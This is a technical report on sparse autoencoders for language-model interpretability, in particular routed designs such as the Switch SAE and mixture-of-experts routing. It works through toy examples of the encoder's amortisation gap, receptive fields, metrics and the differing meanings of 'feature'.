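# Sparse autoencoder features that depend on routing: what counts as a feature, and how well it explains a language model

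## Sparse autoencoders, routing and three senses of "feature"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, use SAEs because a dictionary entry is often far easier to describe than the raw numbers it replaces. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a defence of SAEs as tools for discovery, mentions entries that respond to Arabic text and to citations in scientific papers. Researchers usually interpret each entry as having one meaning that holds for every input.

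Routing complicates that reading. In some newer SAEs, a small function called the router picks part of the dictionary for each input, and the SAE then describes the input using only that part. Many language models also use routing, sending each piece of text to a few of their many internal networks. Whether a dictionary entry responds, and what it means when it doesn't, can therefore depend on where the router sent the input.

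### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still used in many experiments, an activation has 768 numbers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

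A single neuron is the obvious place to look for meaning. It is one coordinate of a layer's hidden vector, at a point where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many, which researchers call polysemantic, respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds a causal condition: two distinct concepts must each activate the neuron strongly, and changing the neuron must change the model's behaviour on both.

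If neurons are the wrong unit, directions may be a better one. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any neuron. Write w₁ for the direction of the first concept and f₁ for the strength with which it is present. The activation is then roughly a weighted sum:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model also has more such directions than dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Overlap between these directions causes interference, which means that when one concept is present, every concept whose direction overlaps with its own also appears faintly present.

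In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks accept this drawback when concepts are rare. They trained networks to compress five synthetic input properties, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the properties were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the properties were absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

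Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Two concepts share one dimension, and the activation is h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 if its concept is present and 0 if not. A positive h signals the first concept and a negative h the second. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each concept independently appears in 5% of inputs, both appear in 0.25%, and a decoder that cuts off negative values recovers about 95% of the variance of each concept. The best purely linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the concepts are. Reading concepts out of superposition therefore requires a nonlinear step, which SAEs include.

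Neither hypothesis has been established for large language models. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples to the linear one, including concepts spread over several interacting subspaces, and regard it as an approximation that holds in some settings. Polysemantic neurons do not establish superposition, because they can occur without it. Shi and colleagues point out that two concepts can lie on perpendicular directions, with no interference, and still make every neuron polysemantic if those directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

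### The TopK autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, an algorithm might learn the stock from examples. The SAE that most routed methods build on is the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on GPT-2 small and GPT-4. For an activation x it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

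Here b is a learned offset. Each row of the matrix W_enc is an encoder direction, and its dot product with x − b gives one score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is a decoder direction, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the decoder directions of the surviving entries, each multiplied by its score. Training uses no predefined list of concepts and adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small over many activations. Earlier SAEs had no fixed k and instead penalized the total size of z, which also shrank values that should have stayed large.

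A latent consists of an encoder direction, its decoder direction and the value they produce for each input. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and their number is its width. Shi and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because the method has not yet established whether these entries match anything in the model. The researcher chooses the width in advance, so it is not a count of concepts. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. They also cite a dictionary that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were still active.

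A toy SAE with two-dimensional activations, four latents and k = 1 shows the arithmetic. Let b = (1, 1) and x = (4, 3), so x − b = (3, 2). Each latent uses the same direction for detecting and writing.

| Latent | Direction | Score | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −3.0 | 0 |

Latent 3 is selected, so the reconstruction is 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (3.04, 3.72), and the squared error is 0.96² + 0.72² = 1.44.

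### Measuring a dictionary

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. In a TopK SAE it is k, or slightly less if some of the k highest scores are zero. A variant in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n inputs, so the number of active latents can vary widely between inputs and L0 gives only the average.

Explained variance is the share of the variation among activations that the SAE reproduces. It equals 1 − SSE/SST, where SSE is the summed squared error of the reconstructions and SST is the summed squared distance of the activations from their mean. Suppose the toy SAE has a second input, (−2, −1). The mean of the two activations is then (1, 1), and SST is 13 + 13 = 26. Latent 4 has the highest score on the second input, 3, and the reconstruction has a squared error of 4. Adding the first input's squared error of 1.44 gives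 an SSE of 5.44, so explained variance is 1 − 5.44/26, or 0.79.

A high value does not show that the dictionary has found structure in the activations. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each, and would reveal no structure. Variance is also a poor guide to what the language model uses. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents in the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the output and the activations in later layers used two latents in that neighbourhood.

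Loss recovered addresses that second problem. The experimenter replaces the activation with its reconstruction while the language model runs, and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. A score of 1 means the predictions get no worse, and a score of 0 means they get as bad as when the activation is replaced with zeros. In an invented example, the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 11.0 with zeros and 3.4 with the reconstruction, so loss recovered is (11.0 − 3.4)/(11.0 − 3.0) = 0.95.

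The scale makes reconstructions look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues recovers 98.2% of the loss on this scale, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some researchers use the average activation as the baseline instead of zeros, and scores on the two scales are not comparable.

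### Mixture-of-experts layers

Researchers first used routing in language models to add parameters without running all of them on every token. In a standard layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, which this report calls model experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the steps. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix and obtains one score sᵢ per expert. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

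pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The layer keeps the experts with the highest pᵢ, runs only those, and outputs the weighted sum of their results, Σ pᵢEᵢ(x). With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the layer keeps two experts, its output is 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x). Some designs apply the softmax to the selected scores alone, which makes the two weights 0.73 and 0.27. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard layer this way. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that appears in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), sends each token to 8 of 128 experts per layer, so it uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token.

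Without a correction, such a router tends to collapse onto a few experts. Experts learn only from the tokens they receive, so a small early advantage grows and leaves the other experts untrained. To prevent this, developers usually add a load-balancing loss. A common form is N Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of inputs that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts, this equals 1 when they are used equally and 4 when the router sends every input to one expert with probability 1. Mankash and colleagues mention an alternative that adjusts the selection scores directly, without changing the training objective.

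Lasy and colleagues argue that the balancing term pushes the router to spread similar tokens over different experts when a batch is small, because most of the tokens may then come from texts on similar subjects. A route therefore reflects the balancing term as well as the content of the text.

### Two kinds of zero

A TopK SAE and a mixture-of-experts layer are easy to confuse because both use a top-k step and leave most of their parts inactive. The SAE applies TopK after its encoder has scored every latent, whereas the mixture-of-experts layer selects experts before running them. A routed SAE adds this earlier kind of selection to the dictionary. It divides the latents among several smaller SAEs, called dictionary experts, and for each activation it scores only the latents in the experts that the router has chosen. TopK then picks among these candidates. Every other latent is a non-candidate,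 and its value is zero whatever the activation contains.

Suppose the toy SAE has latents 1 and 2 in one dictionary expert and latents 3 and 4 in another, and the router sends x = (4, 3) to the first. Latent 1 is now selected with a score of 3, the reconstruction is (4, 1), and the squared error rises from 1.44 to 4. Latent 2 is zero because its score was only 2. Latent 3 is zero because the router excluded it, although its score of 3.4 would have been the highest of all. If the second input goes to the second expert, explained variance over the two inputs falls from 0.79 to 0.69. This split is a bad one, chosen by hand. A trained router would avoid some such losses, but a zero could still mean either that a latent scored too low or that it was never scored.

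In a real dictionary, most zeros can be the uninformative kind. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) describes a dictionary for one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a Google model with 128 experts in that layer, of which eight run for each token. Each of the model's experts has its own bank of 512 latents, making 65,536 in all. A token opens only the banks of its eight experts, which gives 4,096 candidates, and each bank keeps its four highest-scoring latents. So 32 latents are selected, 4,064 are scored and rejected, and 61,440 are never scored. For about 94% of the unselected latents, then, a zero doesn't show whether the activation matched them. In a minor third case, a bank may fill one of its four places with a latent whose score is exactly zero, so a selected latent is not always active.

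An analyst can still compute the score a non-candidate latent would have had by applying its encoder direction to the activation afterwards. But training never corrected the latent on inputs routed elsewhere, so its score there may be meaningless even if it is sensible on the inputs it normally receives.

Routes can be learned or native. A learned route comes from a router trained together with the SAE to improve reconstruction, subject to load balancing. The Switch SAE in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) uses such a router to send each activation to one dictionary expert. A native route comes from the language model's own router, which was trained before the SAE as part of a model that predicts text. The SAE uses this router unchanged, as in the Gemma dictionary. Both kinds of route limit which latents can fire together.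 In a Switch SAE, two latents in different dictionary experts never fire on the same token, even if the things they respond to constantly occur together.

### Three senses of "feature"

This report has so far used "latent", "direction" and "concept" where the literature often uses the single word "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that the word is used for neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits, and attributes this variety to real disagreement over the right level of analysis. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They leaned towards the third but did not commit to it.

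Three senses of "feature" matter for routed dictionaries. A feature can be a property of the input, such as being about coffee, which the text has or lacks before any model processes it. Peng and colleagues call this a concept and reserve "feature" for a number that the network computes.

A feature can also be a direction in activation space. In this sense, it is part of the language model at a particular layer, whether or not anybody trains an SAE there. Barez and colleagues use a broader definition that includes curved and multidimensional structures, and they require that the structure both predict the concept and causally affect how the model handles it.

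Finally, a feature can be one latent of one trained dictionary. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses this technical meaning and treats how such latents relate to human concepts as an open question. A feature in this sense depends on the dictionary's width, on k and on the random starting point of training. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) note that separate training runs learn different sets of latents, and they argue for more repeatable SAEs.

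In easy cases the three senses coincide. Suppose that the toy language model marks coffee with the direction (0.6, 0.8), and that the activation (4, 3) comes from a sentence about grinding beans and filling the pot. The property is present, the activation extends 3.4 units along the coffee direction when measured from the offset b, and latent 3 fires at 3.4 in the unrouted SAE. If the same activation is instead sent to the dictionary expert that holds latents 1 and 2, the sentence is still about coffee and the activation is unchanged, but latent 3 is zero, so anyone who reads only the latents would conclude that coffee is absent.

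A latent can also be active without the property that gave it its label. Latent 3, for example, might fire on the word "coffin", perhaps because of the shared spelling. A second training run might produce no latent near (0.6, 0.8) and cover coffee with two narrower latents, even though the direction in the language model is unchanged. Or both dictionary experts might learn nearly the same coffee latent, each for the inputs it receives. There would then be one property, one direction and two latents, and whether they count as one feature or two depends on which sense of "feature" is used.

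A feature is route-dependent if its presence, meaning or identity depends on which expert, region of activation space, or broader "parent" latent (one that gates narrower latents) the input was assigned to. Whether an input is about coffee cannot depend on the route, because that is settled before any router runs. A latent in a routed dictionary is always route-dependent, at least in its presence, because it can fire only when the route makes it a candidate.

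## Why one fixed dictionary may not suit every input

A standard SAE describes different inputs with different latents, but it uses the same encoder and decoder for all of them. There are four main reasons to doubt that this suits every input: the compute the encoder requires, the encoder's accuracy, the shapes of concepts in activation space, and the way a language model's layers treat different regions of that space. Some of these reasons justify only a better encoder, not a dictionary divided into experts.

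### The cost of scoring every latent

Each score is a dot product with one encoder direction, so for an SAE with n latents and m-dimensional activations, the encoder needs about mn multiplications per token. The decoder adds up only k directions, so it needs about mk. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on Qwen2.5-3B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. At that size, an ordinary SAE needs about 34 million multiplications per token for the encoder and about 131,000 for the decoder. With 16 million latents, the width that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, the encoder would need about 33 billion at this layer. Running Qwen2.5-3B itself takes roughly 3 billion, one per parameter.

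Routing reduces this computation. Suppose the 16,384 latents form 64 dictionary experts of 256 latents each, and a router picks one expert. The SAE then computes 64 dot products for the router and 256 for the expert, about 51 times fewer than without routing. Mudide and colleagues built the Switch SAE to reduce computation in this way. However, every latent still stays in memory, and each expert learns from only part of the data.

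The argument assumes that a useful dictionary has to be very wide. Developers have trained very wide dictionaries, but this is weak evidence that the width is needed. Most of the latents in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were inactive, and some latents in wide dictionaries may just split single concepts into finer pieces.

Designs without a router can also reduce the resources a wide dictionary needs, but the largest reductions lower its quality. In Mendoza-Smith's expander SAE, each latent reads and writes only d randomly chosen coordinates of the activation, though the encoder still scores every latent on every input. With d = 7, the decoder for Qwen2.5-3B has 114,688 learned values instead of 33.6 million, and the loss recovered at layer 12 is 0.83, against 0.98 for the ordinary SAE. The same setting does much worse on Llama-3.2-1B, with 0.61 against 0.96. Latents are also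 harder to interpret when d is very small. Two language models rated the coherence of latents from Pythia-70M, which has 512-dimensional activations, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary latents averaged 3.59, those with d = 200 averaged 3.72, and those with d = 7 averaged 2.83.

### When a better code exists than the encoder finds

An encoder can assign poor values to latents even when the dictionary is good, as the toy SAE from the previous section shows. Latents 3 and 1, with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), have the two highest scores on the centred activation (3, 2). With k = 2, TopK keeps both, and the decoder adds 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) to 3 × (1, 0), which gives (5.04, 2.72). The squared error is 4.68, more than three times the error with k = 1, because the two directions overlap and the shared part is counted twice. The same two latents would reproduce (3, 2) exactly with the values 2.5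 and 1.5.

Orthogonal matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, finds those values. It picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, picks the latent that best matches the remainder, and recalculates the values of all the latents chosen so far. It has to repeat this search for every input. An SAE encoder instead learns one quick rule for all inputs, which statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the loss from using the code this rule produces instead of the best code.

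A trained encoder can avoid some double counting, because its encoder directions need not equal its decoder directions. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the encoder cannot avoid all of it. Their theorem covers N concepts in an activation space of M dimensions, where M is smaller than N and at most K concepts are present at once, with K at least 2. It assumes that M is at least K log(N/K) and that the directions are spread out enough for a good algorithm to recover every code. Even then, an encoder made of one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity must get some codes wrong. The proof uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero.

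Three concepts in a plane show why one fixed dictionary may not suit every input. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5, and at most two concepts are present at once, each with a positive strength. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, each of their latents scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the right value. Doubling the encoder directions corrects this, but then a concept that appears alone at strength 1 scores 2 instead of 1.

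The general proof works the same way. When concept 1 appears alone, its latent's score must equal the concept's strength. When concept 2 is also present, latent 1 must still give the same value. The encoder is linear, so the two concepts' contributions add, and concept 2 must therefore contribute nothing to latent 1's score. The same holds for every pair, so each latent must respond only to its own concept. That would require N independent readings from an activation with only M dimensions, which is impossible. The argument also applies to TopK, which passes the selected scores on unchanged.

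The theorem is a worst-case result. It requires exact recovery of every permitted code and does not quantify the gap. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that a ReLU encoder recovers most randomly drawn codes if the encoder starts close to the true dictionary.

Their experiments used data generated from 16 known concepts in 8 dimensions, with 3 present at a time, and measured how well the inferred strengths correlated with the true ones. They compared the ordinary encoder with a multilayer perceptron (an encoder with an extra hidden layer), with sparse coding (which solves for each code and learns the dictionary at the same time), and with an SAE whose encoder they replaced with optimisation after training. Given the true dictionary, the extra layer improved the correlation by nearly 10%, and optimisation did best. When each method had to learn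 its own dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by over 10%, but optimising over the SAE's dictionary gave about the same result as the SAE's own encoder.

They also trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 small and asked GPT-4o to describe 500 latents from each. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the descriptions to predict which texts activate a latent. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 with the extra layer and about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and a sparse-coding method. Sparse coding's lower score suggests that accurate inference isn't what makes latents interpretable, though the authors suspect that they trained it poorly. The test used only strongly activating examples and did not check whether GPT-2 uses what the more powerful encoder found.

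In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, which Klindt also co-wrote, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that the dictionary matters more than the encoder. They trained SAEs on synthetic data in which certain concepts never occurred together, then tested them on those missing combinations. When FISTA, an algorithm that solves for each code from scratch, used the true dictionary, it allowed a classifier to reach about 97% accuracy. With the SAE's dictionary, FISTA recovered the concepts hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the learned directions were wrong and better inference could not correct them. This agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' result for learned dictionaries.

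Using FISTA to compute the codes while learning the dictionary worked for up to about 500 concepts. At 5,000, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. On Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using such codes averaged 95.8% accuracy on eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% using a TopK SAE and 95.6% using the raw activations. Those datasets do not hold out combinations of concepts, so they do not test for the failure seen in the synthetic data.

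A linear router closes the gap completely in the three-concept example. One expert has latents 1 and 2, another has latents 2 and 3, and a third has latents 3 and 1. The router compares the activation with the direction halfway between each expert's two latents and picks the expert whose direction is closest. This is always the right expert, and inside it, two latents in two dimensions can have an exact linear encoder. This requires six latents for three concepts, because each concept appears in two experts.

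The amount of duplication needed grows quickly. With 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, an expert can hold at most 8 latents without the theorem applying inside it. There are 560 possible triples of concepts, and an expert with 8 latents covers 56 of them, so covering them all takes at least ten experts and 80 latents. Without such duplication, a router that picks one expert leaves out part of any input whose concepts lie in different experts. The router also has to recognise the right combination from a linear reading of the activation, the same kind of reading that made the encoder fail. Routing can therefore make inference easier within an expert, but it moves part of the difficulty to the router, and choosing the wrong expert excludes the right latents.

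Results from Mendoza-Smith fit the idea that small dictionaries are easier to encode. With 240 or 816 latents, far fewer than the 2,048 dimensions, matching pursuit raised loss recovered by at most 0.007. With 16,384 expander latents and d = 7, the gain was 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. But width is not the only difference, because the expander encoders had to reuse the decoder's few coordinates, while the small SAEs had separate, unrestricted encoders. Matching pursuit would be slow as an everyday replacement for the encoder, since it processed about 13,000 tokens per second, compared with the encoder's 1.8 million.

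### The shapes an encoder can isolate

An encoder also restricts the region of activation space where a latent can fire. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls this region the latent's receptive field, a term from neuroscience. A ReLU latent fires when w·x + c is positive, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent fires only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, and its receptive field consists of wedges that widen away from a central point.

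A latent can respond to just one concept only if that concept's activations lie in a region the encoder can separate from the rest. Every SAE design therefore assumes something about the shape of concepts. Conversely, someone who knows the shape can design an encoder for it. Hindupur and colleagues call this correspondence a duality.

An experiment on two-dimensional data shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. Each cluster of points stood for a concept, with some clusters close to the origin and others further out. A straight line can separate an outer cluster from all the others, but not an inner one, because any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains some of the outer ones. A latent that fires on all of one cluster and on two others of equal size has a recall of 1, a precision of 1/3 and so an F1 score of 0.5. The best latents of ReLU SAEs reached an F1 score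 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent a learned threshold, did no better.

TopK has a different weakness. In another experiment, the clusters had between 6 and 126 internal dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, because it uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated inputs.

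Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both problems. It gives each latent a prototype Wᵢ, a point in activation space, and computes

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − W₁‖², −λ‖x − W₂‖², …)

Sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative values that add up to 1, usually with many exact zeros. It does so by subtracting a common threshold τ from every score and cutting off what is negative. The term ‖x‖² appears in every score and cancels, which leaves

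zᵢ = ReLU(2λWᵢ·x − λ‖Wᵢ‖² − τ(x))

The threshold τ depends on the average score of the active latents. Within a region of inputs that activate the same latents, τ is a linear function of x, and this function differs between regions. SpaDE is thus a ReLU SAE with a different linear encoder in each region, although it has no separate router. Its best latents reached an F1 score of 1 on both kinds of cluster.

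This is good evidence that an encoder's shape matters, but weaker evidence for dividing the dictionary. SpaDE changes only the encoder and keeps one decoder for all inputs. Its tests on language used small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, and all the experiments concerned mutually exclusive concepts, whereas many concepts in ordinary text can occur together. Sometimes changing the training objective is enough. Standard SAEs for images treat neighbouring patches as unrelated. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) added a loss term that links neighbouring patches, which improved the recovery of synthetic concepts in 288 of 300 settings.

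*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how a fixed dictionary handles concepts that are not single directions. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, activations for days of the week, years, colours and temperatures lie on curved, low-dimensional surfaces. The model seems to use these surfaces, since moving an activation from the centre of "Wednesday" towards that of "Thursday" changes the output smoothly.

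An SAE could capture such a surface with a few latents that all fire everywhere on it and whose directions span the space it occupies. It could also tile the surface with latents that each respond to a small part. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five types and found an inefficient mixture of the two. On the surface for years, for example, some latents responded to the last digit, so they fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Reconstructing a surface took many more latents than the surface has dimensions.

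A global dictionary can approximate a curve with short straight pieces, but each latent then describes only one piece. Routing by region would make these pieces explicit, as mixtures of factor analyzers do by fitting a small set of directions in each region, but it would not reconnect them. If Wednesday and Thursday went to different dictionary experts, an analyst would find it harder to see that their latents belong to one surface. Bhalla and colleagues instead look for groups of latents that tend to fire together or exclude one another, which requires no router.

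### Different linear maps in different regions

Another argument is that the same change to an activation can have different effects on the language model's later computation, depending on the starting point. For example, one neuron might compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ is larger, increasing it raises the first neuron's output and leaves the second at zero. If x₂ is much larger, the same increase leaves the first neuron at zero and lowers the second neuron's output.

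Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, applied this idea to whole networks. Every ReLU neuron divides the input space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. The neurons cut the space into regions with flat sides, called polytopes. Inside one polytope the same neurons are always on, so the network acts as a single linear map plus a constant. Neighbouring polytopes differ in whether one neuron is on, and usually have similar maps. They therefore proposed groups of nearby polytopes, rather than directions, as the basic units of meaning.

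They tested three predictions, one of which was that small regions would have a single meaning even where neurons do not. They clustered activations from GPT-2 small and from the image classifier InceptionV1, and most clusters looked coherent. Clustering only the on-off patterns also produced coherent groups. In the same experiment, directions that they extracted from GPT-2 small with a standard factorisation method were mostly coherent too, even across many polytopes, which is evidence for the opposing view.

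They also predicted that more boundaries would separate different concepts than similar ones. In InceptionV1, boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was statistically significant, grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network. Finally, they predicted that scaling an activation up or down would change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. This held only in part. The density peaked about halfway between the activation and the origin, but the class also changed at large scales, where boundaries were sparse.

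Black and colleagues were unsure whether the idea's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a list of regions does not break an input down into parts that can be understood separately. The early SAE papers of 2023, one of which Sharkey co-wrote, kept directions that are valid everywhere. Regional linear maps have since returned in less extreme forms, such as SpaDE's encoder.

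Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, asked whether an ordinary feed-forward layer, which runs all its neurons on every token, behaves like a mixture of experts. The answer depends on the inputs. For random Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, a mixture with fewer than d/2 active neurons cannot even copy its input accurately, unless the number of expert combinations is enormous. If each input is a sum of k vectors from a nearly orthogonal dictionary, a mixture with k active neurons can approximate any linear map. The construction gives each dictionary vector its own one-neuron expert, which measures how much of that vector is present and writes the corresponding output. The router activates the k experts whose vectors occur in the input.

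To test this on real models, Boix-Adsera trained substitutes for the middle feed-forward layers of Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M. Some substitutes were smaller ordinary layers. Others combined a small ordinary layer with 10,000 or 100,000 one-neuron experts, and only a few of these experts ran for each token. For Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M, some of the mixtures matched an ordinary substitute with an eighth as many active neurons. On Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance, the mixtures had little advantage.

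The control makes it likely that the advantage comes from structure in the activations and not just from the mixtures' greater total size. However, the experts are parts of trained substitutes, and nobody located them in the original weights. The result supports using different parts of a layer for different inputs, but it does not show that one direction has different meanings in different regions. The theorem that motivates the experiment assumes a single dictionary for all inputs, and with one neuron per expert, selecting experts is much like selecting latents with TopK.

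### The case for a single dictionary

An unrouted SAE needs no load-balancing term, and its latents are directly comparable across inputs. A researcher can count how often a latent fires in two collections of text, or label it once, without first checking which sentences it was eligible to fire on.

A single dictionary also matches the way a transformer reads its residual stream. An ordinary attention or feed-forward layer rescales the whole activation, then multiplies it by a weight matrix that is the same for every token. Suppose a feed-forward neuron has input weights u, and a concept with direction w is present at strength f. Rescaling aside, the concept adds f(u·w) to the neuron's input, whatever else the activation contains. Other concepts may affect whether the neuron switches on, but they do not change this contribution. On this view, the polytopes describe how the model processes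 its concepts, and the concepts keep the same directions in every polytope. The coherent directions that Black and colleagues found across polytopes fit this view. Mixture-of-experts layers fit it less well, because the token's route determines which weights multiply the activation.

The same observation is a reason to tolerate some of the amortisation gap. A feed-forward layer, like the encoder, starts with one linear map and a nonlinearity, so the next layer may also be unable to extract a concept that only a long optimisation can extract. O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations are the product of many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation, so a simple encoder may be too weak to describe them.

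A model could store many more concepts than its next layer can read accurately in one linear step. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish between storing concepts as directions and recovering them with a linear map. For a million concepts with 100 present at a time, they calculate that about 920 dimensions are enough for a nonlinear method, whereas linear recovery needs about 20,000, using a bound from Garg and colleagues. A typical activation has about 4,000 dimensions, which is between these two figures, although both leave out constant factors.

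This weakens the case for a simple encoder more than the case for a single dictionary. Matching pursuit, an encoder with an extra layer, and SpaDE all choose codes more flexibly while keeping one list of decoder directions. All three can address poor inference, and SpaDE can also address some mismatched shapes. Every latent remains a candidate for every input, so these methods don't save computation by leaving most of the dictionary unscored.

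## How routed sparse autoencoders work and what they gain in reconstruction

The Switch SAE divides its latents among N experts, each a small TopK SAE, and runs only one expert for each activation, so most latents are not computed. Mudide and colleagues adapted the design from language models that send each token to a single expert, in which the experts are feed-forward networks.

### One expert per activation

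The router subtracts a learned offset from the activation x, multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per expert, and turns the N scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W_router(x − b_router))

The expert i with the highest probability then runs alone. It is a TopK SAE with its own encoder and decoder, and all experts share one offset b:

Eᵢ(x − b) = W_dec,i TopK(W_enc,i(x − b))

x̂ = pᵢ Eᵢ(x − b) + b

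The factor pᵢ makes the router trainable. A tiny change to the router's weights usually doesn't change which probability is highest, so selection alone gives those weights a gradient of zero. Multiplying the output by pᵢ makes the error depend smoothly on the router's weights.

Suppose the router in the toy SAE from the first section gives x = (4, 3) a score of 2 for the expert with latents 3 and 4 and a score of 0 for the other expert, so that p = 0.88. Latent 3 still fires at 3.4, but the decoder's output shrinks to 0.88 × 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstruction is (2.80, 3.40). The squared error rises from 1.44 to 1.60. For any p, it is 1.44 + 11.56(1 − p)², so training pushes the router towards greater certainty.

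If the router had picked the expert with latents 1 and 2, the error would have been 4 + 9(1 − p)², which also falls as p rises. The gradient therefore raises p for whichever expert ran, even the worse one, because the SAE never computes the other expert's output. At the same p, the gradient is larger for the expert that reconstructs more of the activation (11.56 against 9). Over many similar inputs this favours the better expert, while the experts adapt to the inputs they receive, but the router isn't guaranteed to find the best assignment.

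The same factor changes how to read a latent's value. In an ordinary SAE with decoder directions of length 1, a latent with a value of 3.4 adds 3.4 units of its direction to the reconstruction. In a Switch SAE, it adds 3.4 units if the router's probability p is 1 and 1.7 units if p is 0.5. Comparing a latent's strength on two tokens therefore requires multiplying each value by that token's p.

Training minimises the squared error plus α times the load-balancing loss from the first section:

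L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · N Σ fᵢPᵢ

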